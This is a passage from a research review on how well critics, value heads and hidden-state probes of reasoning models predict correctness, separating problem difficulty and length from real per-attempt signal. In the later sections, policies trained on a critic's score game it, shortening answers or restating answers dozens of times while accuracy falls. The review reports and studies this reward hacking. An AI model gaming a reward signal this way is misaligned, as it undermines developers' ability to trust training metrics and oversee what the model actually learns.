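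The 0.90 comes from counting pairs. Ten attempts are correct and ten are incorrect, which makes 100 correct-incorrect pairs. In 81 of them, the correct attempt is at the easy problem and the incorrect one is at the hard problem, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair, the reverse is true, so the score ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem, so their scores tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

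### Splitting the AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, states the general rule. The correct and the incorrect attempt in a pair are either at the same problem or at different problems. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The within-problem AUROC is an average across problems, weighted by each problem's number of correct-incorrect pairs. Problems that the model always or never solves have no such pairs, so they don't count towards it.

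The share λ shrinks quickly as problems are added. Take M problems with k attempts each, and let p be the observed solve rate of a problem. That problem supplies kp × k(1 − p) pairs of its own, while the whole set has Mkp̄ × Mk(1 − p̄) pairs, where p̄ is the average solve rate. Dividing one total by the other gives

λ = (1/M) × [average of p(1 − p)] / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

For the two problems above, this is ½ × 0.09/0.25 = 0.18. For 500 problems, half of each kind, it is 0.00072. If the within-problem AUROC then rose from chance to perfect and the between-problem AUROC stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. A pooled AUROC over many problems is therefore practically equal to the between-problem AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar λ of 0.00068 in a real dataset of 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each.

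Medical statisticians worked this out earlier for patients grouped by hospital. Van Oirbeek and Lesaffre (2010), in *An application of Harrell's C-index to PH frailty models*, split the concordance index, which equals AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes, into within-group and between-group parts. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that the within-group part matters most when doctors use a model to choose among the patients of one hospital. They also show that the average within-group index can depend on how the groups are weighted. For deaths after brain injury in 35 European centres, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Reports of within-problem AUROC should therefore state how they weight the problems.

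Researchers outside language modelling skip the comparison too. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed algorithms that monitor people's mental wellbeing and found that about 77% of the studies ignored each patient's baseline state. A person who is usually cheerful will probably be cheerful tomorrow, so an algorithm can often predict their mood correctly without using any data from their phone.

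### Why one attempt per problem is not enough

With one attempt per problem, no two attempts share a problem, so λ is exactly 0. In one extreme case, the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, and the score reflects which half a problem belongs to. In another, the model has an even chance on every problem, and the score reflects something in the attempt that determines whether it succeeds. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, and the two tables of scores and outcomes could be identical. Adding more problems would not distinguish the cases, but adding a second attempt at each problem would, because the two attempts would always have the same outcome in the first case and would differ about half the time in the second.

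Researchers who have only one attempt per problem can still test whether the score predicts correctness better than a baseline that sees only the question. This is weaker evidence, because a poor baseline misses some of the problem's difficulty, and the score can then beat it just by recognising hard problems. In an extreme case, a baseline that used only the length of the question might do no better than chance, and none of the score's accuracy would be attributed to problem difficulty.

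### A signal after four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had small models attempt 1,500 problems once each. Half the problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and half from its two hardest. A probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted the outcome with an average AUROC of 0.84. David took this as evidence of "internal self-assessment" that begins almost immediately.

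David's baselines were the length of the prefix and the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how spread out they are), which together reached an AUROC of 0.59. Neither is a good measure of difficulty. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Given those rates, a predictor using only whether a problem was in the easy or the hard half would have had an AUROC of 0.77. David also reported the halves separately, and after four tokens the probe reached 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. But problems within each half still differ in difficulty, and with only one attempt at each problem, David could not hold difficulty fixed.

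Bulut rebuilt the experiment using another researcher's published dataset of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Bulut ran these texts through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states and fitted David's type of probe. On eight attempts per problem, the pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919), close to David's figure. Bulut then tested the probe on all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. The average AUROC within these problems was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) when weighted by each problem's number of failures, and 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562) when weighted by its number of pairs of right and wrong attempts. The within-problem average was also indistinguishable from chance at each of the nine later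 positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

This is good evidence that the pooled result at four tokens came from the problems. The later part of the curve is less settled. In David's data the pooled AUROC stayed around 0.8 until past 100 tokens, whereas in Bulut's it had fallen to 0.586 by the sixteenth token. Bulut attributes the fall to information about the problem fading from the latest hidden states as the model writes. That doesn't explain David's slower decline, and the two experiments used different models and samples of problems.

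Even a perfect value head would have a within-problem AUROC near 0.5 after four tokens, unless the opening words affect the chance of success. Before the first token, every attempt at a problem has the same true value, and four tokens, which contain hardly any reasoning, will usually change it very little. Bulut's result is therefore evidence against early self-assessment, but we can infer little from it about a critic's score near the end of an attempt.

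### The signal that remained

A probe trained on many problems may mainly learn their difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. After finishing the planned analyses, Bulut tested for this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state, then training a new probe on some problems and testing it on others. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens (0.490), but it reached 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) after 32 and scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions.

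Bulut also fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems. At four tokens, three of them had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92, and most of the rest showed no signal. The model rarely failed on those three, which accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first, which a probe could detect from the opening words. In the third, the lengths matched, so the difference must have been in the content. Some information about the attempt therefore exists this early, but in these data it is weak on average and partly a matter of style.

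*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a stronger early signal in models that apply the same layers repeatedly. It compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question after 48 tokens, before either had stated its result. On 73 held-out pairs, the AUROC was 0.740 (0.636 to 0.831). A simple model of which words appeared in those 48 tokens did equally well, so the hidden states may have contained no information beyond what was in the text. Still, the result shows that Bulut's near-zero average does not hold in every setting.

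Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same mixture in coding agents. Their hidden-state probes had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513 for two models. For agents built on Llama models, within-task AUROC using simpler features, such as message lengths and error counts, rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, over a fixed set of runs. The signal was also stronger for weaker models, possibly because they fail in obvious ways. Across 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490.

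### How well does difficulty predict on its own?

Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 problems. The predictor for each attempt was the solve rate of the *other* attempts at the same problem. For 92% of problems, there was only one other attempt. The predictor used neither the question nor the reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.873 (0.870 to 0.876). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached 0.917 (0.875 to 0.938), using 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 questions.

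Published AUROCs for probes of reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95, and Bulut's predictor falls within that range. The published figures come from other models and datasets, so the overlap shows that difficulty could produce such numbers, but not that it did in any particular study. Bulut predicts that the reported advantages of these probes will shrink substantially once studies add a question-only baseline and a within-problem test.

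The solve rate of other attempts is a misleading baseline within a single problem. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each successful attempt has eight successes among the other nine, while the failed one has nine, so the predictor gives the failed attempt the highest score. Its AUROC within any problem is therefore always 0, and a probe can beat it without doing better than chance. The right comparison within a problem is 0.5.

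A question-only baseline can't use past attempts at a new problem, so it has to estimate difficulty from the question. Bulut ran a preregistered test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success in writing before the final evaluation. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts from the text and the identity of the model. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as the average entropy and how far the hidden state moved from one token to the next. Of the 89 MATH problems, Bulut kept 17 for a single final test.

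| Outcome to predict | Baseline AUROC | With early signals | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt succeeds within 16,384 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | +0.026 (−0.054 to +0.167) |
| The model can solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens | 0.875 | 0.785 | −0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033) |

A test counted as a success only if its interval excluded zero, and neither interval did. The first result is only weak evidence against a gain, since its interval allows one as large as 0.167. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 test attempts perfectly, so the early signals could not improve on it, and Ministral-3 had only 17 attempts. The second outcome is a property of the problem, so one would not expect details of a single attempt to help much in predicting it. Bulut considers the test on repeated attempts stronger evidence, which seems right.

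### Reading difficulty before the first token

A stronger question-only baseline is a probe on the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on mathematics and coding problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always chose its most probable next token, the probes' average AUROC over three mathematics datasets was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a model based on the words in the question and 0.61 for one based on the question's length. A score read during the reasoning could therefore comfortably beat a text-based baseline without containing any information that wasn't already in the hidden states before the reasoning began. Bulut acknowledges that such a baseline would have been a harder test.

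The gap isn't always so wide. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.68 for the probe. On coding problems, the word-based model came within a few hundredths of the probe's AUROC for several models. These baselines take little compute and are worth running alongside the probe.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reflect how hard a problem is for students or for the model. They used American school competition problems with known student results and model solve rates. Probes predicted the students' difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's solve rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. But the probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty did. So the hidden states contain some information about what is hard for this model in particular, as Kadavath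 and colleagues had found for P(IK).

In mathematics, a model's hidden states may contain little information about its correctness that another model's states lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. On mathematical reasoning, these probes did as well as probes trained on the model's own states, for every model tested. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so one model's states help predict another's results. Where the models disagreed, a model's own states gave a modest advantage on factual questions but none in mathematics. If a probe works equally well from another model's states, it can hardly be detecting the first model's assessment of its own attempt.

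Pre-generation probes got worse when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76, so the information was apparently still there but in a less simple form. A weak linear baseline for a long-reasoning model may therefore underestimate how much information about difficulty the model's states contain.

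### A critic built to estimate difficulty

Some critics receive only the problem, not the attempt. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that trains such a critic to predict the final reward. The critic's output is therefore an estimate of how solvable the problem is, and training compares the reward with this same number at every token of an attempt.

The team ran the policy 64 times on each of 200 problems and compared the solve rates with the critic's predictions. The correlation was 0.642, and the rank correlation was 0.664. Sixty-four attempts are enough to estimate a solve rate quite precisely, so most of the gap from a perfect correlation is due to the critic's own error. The true rates clustered near 0 and 1, while the predictions clustered around 0.6 to 0.7. On average, the critic predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved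 and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved.

Even so, the policy trained well. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SPPO averaged 48.06 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.06 for standard training with a critic that scores every token. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter critic worked at least as well as a full-sized one, scoring 58.56 against 58.11. This kind of critic has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so a fairly high correlation with solve rates cannot show that a critic has information about the attempt.

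Wang and colleagues also plotted a standard critic's scores along correct and incorrect attempts at ten randomly chosen problems. The curves overlapped until the last few tokens, as they would if the critic estimated the problem's difficulty and recognised a finished answer but tracked little in between. Ten plots only illustrate the pattern, though, and the critic that Li and colleagues trained ranked attempts at the same problem much better, even among those that ran out of tokens.

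### What is a prefix worth beyond a fresh start?

A score that rises partway through an attempt may reflect insight. The usual check is to cut the text at that point, sample Monte Carlo continuations, and see whether they succeed much more often than continuations from an earlier point. If they do, the model may have had a breakthrough. But Bulut points out that a later cut also leaves less work to do, so the solution may just have begun to fit within the continuations' token limit.

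Bulut's restart control separates a prefix's contribution from the problem's difficulty by comparing continuations of the prefix with fresh attempts that have the same total token budget. For example, if the prefix has 896 tokens and each continuation may use 1,024 more, each fresh attempt may use 1,920. If continuations succeed 75% of the time and fresh attempts 70%, the prefix contributed very little, however highly the value head scored it. If fresh attempts never succeed while continuations still succeed 75% of the time, the prefix contained something that the same amount of new computation could not replace.

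Bulut applied the control to 178 cases, pairing each of the 89 MATH problems with each of the two small models. A case counted as a real breakthrough if continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time and beat the matched restart by at least 50 percentage points, while a restart with 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time. One case qualified. Two others had the required advantage over the matched restart, but a 4,096-token restart solved them.

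The 1 in 178 figure makes breakthroughs look rarer than the data warrant. Bulut classed 84 of the cases as unsolved, and in another 43 the model could already solve the problem from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer. That leaves 51 cases in which a breakthrough could have occurred partway through. Each case also had only one original attempt, and most success rates came from four or eight samples.

The prefixes also had some value. In a group of 13 long Ministral-3 attempts, nine allowed an exact comparison, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. But restarting with a larger budget reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13. The existing reasoning mostly saved tokens and seldom made an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable.

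The token budget affects how hard a problem is. Among the later-added problems, excluding those the models solved almost at once, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12% across this range. A head fitted under one token limit may therefore misjudge solvability under another, and a rising score may partly reflect how much of the budget remains.

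### Is difficulty not a legitimate part of value?

If the goal is to forecast eventual success, a value head should take difficulty into account and shouldn't be penalised for doing so. Difficulty estimates have also proved useful in practice. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of their best model at about 70% lower cost. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a limit of 2 million tokens. Choosing tasks by estimated solve rate and token use solved 162, compared with 53 when taking them in turn.

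A value head may reasonably start from a low score on a hard problem, but this does not show that it detects errors in an attempt. To show that, a researcher has to find that its score differs between better and worse attempts at the same problem. Even a high within-problem AUROC leaves length, style and confidence as possible explanations, since these also vary between attempts.

The distinction matters whenever someone has to act on a single attempt. In the coding replays, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a monitor that stopped runs it predicted would fail. With the monitor, the agent solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, depending on the budget, although none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. In simulations, stopping runs early helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.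 The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

A single score can still indicate both difficulty and correctness if it is read at different points in the response. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied certainty, a common stand-in for correctness that measures how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are. Across five models and four measures of certainty, it distinguished easy questions from hard ones better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. The information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample and late certainty to weight the votes among them. This raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and reduced the number of generated tokens by 82.4%,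 compared with a plain majority vote over 256 answers. Most of the benefit was the token saving, which came from the information about difficulty.

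## What did one trained critic's score turn out to contain?

In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked whether a critic could be good enough to replace the answer-checking program as the source of reward, although many developers had dropped critics because they doubted the estimates. They measured what their critic's score depended on, then trained policies to raise that score. By the end of an attempt, the score ranked correct attempts above incorrect ones at the same problem fairly well. It also varied with length among attempts with the same outcome, and a policy rewarded with the raw score learned to write short answers and became less accurate.

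### Nine critics and ten policies

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 45,000 long solutions. They then used one copy as the policy and another as the critic, and trained both with reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Over 800 steps, the critic learned from 563,200 attempts that a verifier had marked correct or incorrect.

They saved the critic every 100 steps up to step 900 and tested all nine versions on attempts by ten versions of the policy. Each policy made 32 attempts at each of the same 512 problems, or 16,384 attempts per policy. Between 323 and 360 of the problems had both correct and incorrect attempts, and each of these counted equally towards the within-problem AUROC. The table gives averages over the ten policies for the critics from steps 100, 800 and 900. The team later used the step-800 critic as a reward.

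| AUROC | Step 100 | Step 800 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.913 | 0.960 | 0.965 |
| Within-problem, all attempts | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.842 |
| Within-problem, finished attempts only | 0.608 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Within-problem, unfinished attempts only | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.835 |

Ranking attempts at the same problem from shortest to longest gave 0.583. Any score that falls as length increases produces this ranking, so a preference for short attempts alone cannot explain 0.84.

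The lower figures for finished attempts are more troubling. Only 8% to 14% of unfinished attempts, which hit the 5,120-token limit, were correct. Problems with both finished and unfinished attempts therefore supply many easy pairs, and removing the unfinished attempts removes those pairs. A finished attempt already contains its answer, so a perfect value head would score it 1 or 0 and reach an AUROC of 1. The step-800 critic instead ranked the incorrect attempt higher in about one pair in four.

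Li and colleagues cite the high AUROC on unfinished attempts as evidence that the critic does more than detect whether an attempt ran out of tokens. They are right, but an unfinished attempt can count as correct only if it already contains the correct answer, so the critic could do well on this group partly by detecting whether any answer has appeared.

The critic may also have learned some of the answers. It trained on each problem about four times, with eight attempts each time, and Li and colleagues don't report whether the 512 test problems were new to it. A critic that had learned a problem's answer could rank finished attempts by comparing their answers with it, without following the reasoning. Testing the critic on new problems would show how much this affects its scores.

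The team also suggest using explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for, as a low-compute sign of a good critic. Across the nine critics, the explained variance logged during training correlated 0.91 with within-problem AUROC. But all nine came from one training run in which both rose, so anything else that improved during the run would have correlated with within-problem AUROC too.

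### What the score reflects as an attempt grows

To find out when information about the attempt enters the score, the team cut 1,024 attempts (eight at each of 128 problems) at various lengths and scored the prefixes with the step-800 critic. On 46 of the problems, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Prefix length in tokens | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Share of score variance between problems |
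|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% |

At 256 tokens, knowing which problem an attempt belongs to is enough to predict the critic's score almost exactly, so the pooled AUROC of 0.958 comes from recognising hard problems. Over the next 5,000 tokens, the within-problem AUROC rose by 0.317, while the pooled AUROC rose by only 0.021. A reader who saw only the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that the critic could tell from the start which attempts would succeed, and that reading further hardly helped.

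A good value head should behave roughly like this, because its target is the problem's solvability at the start of an attempt and the attempt's outcome at the end. But the early figures are noisy. At 512 tokens, the within-problem AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance.

Part of the later rise comes from answers appearing, because 61.5% of the attempts had finished by 4,096 tokens. The team therefore repeated the analysis on attempts that were still running, and found a within-problem AUROC of 0.844 at 4,096 tokens and as much as 0.921 later. Some of these attempts had probably already stated an answer, although the team describes the prefixes as not yet having produced one. An attempt can state an answer and then keep checking it, and in a sample of 256 attempts from the start of one of the team's later training runs, the policy stated its answer 1.8 times per attempt on average. The number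 of usable problems also fell from 46 to 30 at 4,096 tokens and to 14 where the AUROC peaked. These results are suggestive evidence that the critic can predict the outcome before the answer appears, but a cleaner test would cut each attempt just before its first stated answer.

### Length as a rival explanation

Length helps predict whether an attempt will succeed, so a head trained to predict success would do worse if it ignored length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models write more on harder questions, but that among attempts at questions of similar difficulty, the correct ones are typically shorter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same link between shorter traces and correctness within single questions, across ten reasoning models. The gap can be large. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small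 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made ten attempts at each of 150 problems. On problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, the incorrect ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

Length alone can also do as well as an elaborate probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can find the step at which a failed attempt becomes unrecoverable, meaning that Monte Carlo continuations from there almost never succeed. The baseline picked a step at a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt, since these failures tend to come late. On 2,289 failed attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the one probe tested did worse than the rule in all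 five runs. The reference steps came from only 4 to 16 continuations per prefix, and such noisy labels limit how well any method can do. Averaging five probes did beat the rule in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information beyond length.

Li and colleagues tested whether their critic's score varied with the length of an attempt. Over 16,384 attempts, the average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for attempts at the token limit. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.14. To separate length from correctness, they compared only attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. Score and length still correlated at −0.43, which they call a bias.

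### A forecaster that uses only length

Suppose a policy makes 100 short and 100 long attempts at one problem, and 80 of the short ones and 20 of the long ones are correct. A forecaster that uses only length gives every short attempt 0.8 and every long attempt 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 are correct and 20% of those it scores at 0.2 are correct.

In this example, 80 of the 100 correct attempts are short and score 0.8, and the other 20 are long and score 0.2. Incorrect attempts also score 0.8 if short and 0.2 if long. When the length test holds the outcome fixed, score and length therefore correlate at −1, the strongest "bias" it can find, even though every probability is accurate. The test can show that a score depends on length, but not that the score is miscalibrated.

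The test also doesn't show that the score uses length directly. Suppose some attempts solve the problem by substitution and others by listing cases. Substitution succeeds 90% of the time and listing cases 10%, regardless of length. Of 800 short attempts, 700 use substitution, and of 800 long ones, 100 do. Short attempts are then correct 80% of the time and long ones 20%, as before. A forecaster could use only the method, giving 0.9 for substitution and 0.1 for listing cases. It would be calibrated for both short and long attempts, but its average score would be 0.89 for correct short attempts and 0.55 for correct long ones.

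A theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why. The paper considers scores such as those courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If a score is calibrated in two groups that reoffend at different rates, and prediction is imperfect, then the groups' average scores must differ among those who reoffend, among those who don't, or both. The same theorem applies to a critic that scores short and long attempts at a problem. If long attempts succeed less often, any imperfect critic that is calibrated for both lengths must show some length "bias", with different average scores for short and long attempts among the correct ones, the incorrect ones, or both.

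Whether "bias" is the right word depends on which of two meanings is intended. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) distinguish measurement invariance from prediction invariance. Measurement invariance, here in the strong sense, means that people with the same level of the attribute get the same average score in every group. Prediction invariance means that people with the same score have the same expected outcome in every group. When groups differ on the attribute, a test generally can't satisfy both. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to define bias in terms of measurement invariance, because it concerns what the test measures rather than a later outcome the researcher chooses.

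By that definition, the word is fair for finished attempts, because two correct attempts both have a true value of 1 but the longer one tends to score lower. Testing the second definition would require comparing the success rates of short and long attempts with the same score, which Li and colleagues don't report. Their averages give little sign that the critic unduly favors short attempts. The shortest tenth scored 0.88 on average and was correct 92% of the time, so if anything the critic underrated it. But these averages mix many problems. Within a single problem, where length only weakly predicted success, the critic may still give length too much weight.

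To find out whether length itself changes the score, researchers have to vary length while keeping the content fixed. *CoLD* (2025) compared steps with longer, logically equivalent versions and found that process reward models scored the longer versions higher. The critic's scores show the opposite trend, so a length effect in one scoring model may not have the same direction in another.

The claim that the critic's score tracks reasoning now needs more support, because a higher score need not mean better reasoning if part of the score varies with length among attempts that all succeed. A critic that uses length can still forecast outcomes very well. The within-problem AUROC of 0.84 shows that the score reflects a good deal besides length, but not that it reflects whether the argument is sound.

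### The raw score as a reward

If a score measured correctness alone, a policy could raise it only by becoming more correct. Li and colleagues tested this by training an earlier policy with a limit of 8,192 tokens, using an earlier critic's raw score at the end of each attempt as the only reward. Within 100 steps, attempts became 73% shorter. The average score started 0.19 above the true success rate and ended 0.70 above it. Accuracy on the validation problems fell 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. When the team repeated the test with the later policy and critic, attempts became 35% shorter in 87 steps.

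A policy trained against the length-only forecaster would fail in the same way. Every short attempt earns 0.8, so the policy would learn to write short attempts. Short attempts were 80% correct before training because the policy tended to write briefly when it had found an easy route. Once it wrote briefly without having found one, fewer short attempts would be correct, and the forecaster's 0.8 would be too high.

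The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the critic was miscalibrated at the start, but it does show that a policy could raise the score without raising correctness, which the ranking figures had not shown.

### A length correction and a threshold

The team's remedy was to remove the length trend from the score and then turn the result into a yes-or-no reward. They fitted both parts once, before training, on 512 attempts by the initial policy, of which 53.5% were correct:

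1. Sort the attempts by length into ten equal groups.
2. In each group, find how far the average score of the correct attempts lies above or below the average for all correct attempts. Do the same for the incorrect ones.
3. Average the two differences. This is the group's offset, and the correction subtracts it from the score of every attempt in that range of lengths.
4. Choose the threshold that 53.5% of the corrected scores exceed, which was 0.5215. An attempt above it earns 1, and any other earns 0.

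Suppose that in the shortest group, correct attempts score 0.06 above the average for all correct attempts, and incorrect attempts score 0.10 above the average for all incorrect attempts. The offset is 0.08, midway between these two differences. A short attempt that scores 0.58 is corrected to 0.50, which is below the threshold, so it earns nothing. Because each comparison is between attempts with the same outcome, the correction does not remove the real tendency of long attempts to be wrong more often.

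The resulting rewards agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 attempts, but the rule was fitted to those same attempts. Some offsets also rest on very little data. If 92% of the shortest tenth were correct, as in the larger sample, that group contained only about four incorrect attempts.

On the larger sample, the correction reduced the length trend but did not eliminate it. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct attempts, and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Pooled AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.941. This drop would be expected if the length-related part of the score had been helping to predict outcomes, as length does for the length-only forecaster.

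The corrected and thresholded score was stable as a reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps without the verifier, the average length of attempts stayed within 13% of its starting value. After 300 steps, the policy from one of these runs averaged 41.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for one trained with the verifier. But the initial policy already scored 40.0%, so neither reward had improved it much, and the near tie is weak evidence that the critic can replace the verifier. The reward also became more lenient as the policy changed. The share of attempts it rewarded was at first at most about one point above the true success rate, but by step 300 it was 4.5 to 5.4 points above.

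### What happens without the threshold

The team removed the threshold to see what it contributed, and rewarded the policy with the corrected score itself. Four runs used different correction strengths. Strength in the table is the spread of the offsets among attempts at one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect attempts. Accuracy is measured on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

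| Correction strength | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The attempts became shorter with no correction and longer with the strongest correction, so the policy exploited whatever length trend remained in the score. In three of the four runs, the policy ended below its initial 21.2%. The threshold of 0.5215 prevents this because the policy gains nothing by raising a score further above it.

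The run with the strongest correction also reached the highest accuracy of any run, 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for training with the verifier. With only 30 problems, the best of many evaluations is partly luck, and the team's adjustment for this lowers the 29.2% to 25.7%. That is still above the thresholded runs, which scored 21.4% to 22.7%. The critic may therefore contain useful information that the yes-or-no reward discards, but the gain in this run didn't last.

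By step 250 of that run, the policy was stating its answer 68 times per attempt, up from 1.8, and 91% of attempts never closed their reasoning. Across the run, validation accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of restatements (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). The average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate, so a developer who monitored only that average would have missed the problem.

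In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a general form of this problem, in which removing one unwanted feature from a reward leads the policy to exploit another. When they penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed only on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from such a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Researchers therefore also have to examine what a policy writes after training against the corrected reward.

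Restatement only loosely resembles such a substitute. Attempts in that run also became a third longer, so repeating the answer may have been mainly a way to lengthen them. In the run with 16% correction, restatements hardly increased.

### Stable rankings and shifting thresholds

Measurement invariance also matters when the groups are versions of the critic or the policy, because developers reuse scores and thresholds as training continues. For each of the nine critics, Li and colleagues found the raw-score threshold that best separated correct from incorrect attempts, giving equal weight to accuracy on each. It ranged from 0.46 to 1.08. (The head has no sigmoid, so scores can exceed 1.)

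Between steps 200 and 300, the critic became slightly better at ranking attempts, but the same score corresponded to a different chance of being correct. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.923 to 0.930, while the best threshold rose from 0.46 to 1.08. With the threshold fixed at 0.5215, the share of accepted attempts that were correct fell from 80% to 54%.

Keeping the critic fixed while the policy changed produced a milder version of the same problem. In the runs that stayed stable, the best threshold moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while AUROC showed no significant trend. The team concludes that the critic's ranking remains reliable and only the threshold drifts.

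*When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006) explains how this can happen. A test that favours one group may still rank people correctly within each group, although comparisons between group averages will mislead. One example is an item in a dementia test that asks patients to repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish translation is easier to say, so the item can't be used to compare English and Spanish speakers, but it can still help to rank patients within each group. The ranking within a group suffers too if the test partly measures another attribute that varies within that group, such as education. This applies to the critic, because length varies among attempts at the same problem.

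The evidence for a stable ranking is also weaker than it seems. The test of the changing policy used pooled AUROC, which could stay flat even if the critic got worse at comparing attempts at the same problem.

The length correction did not carry over unchanged to another token limit either. The team refitted the offsets for a run limited to 4,096 tokens, but short and long attempts with the same outcome still scored differently. They had to multiply the new offsets by 1.7 to remove the difference.

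### The same text under a shorter limit

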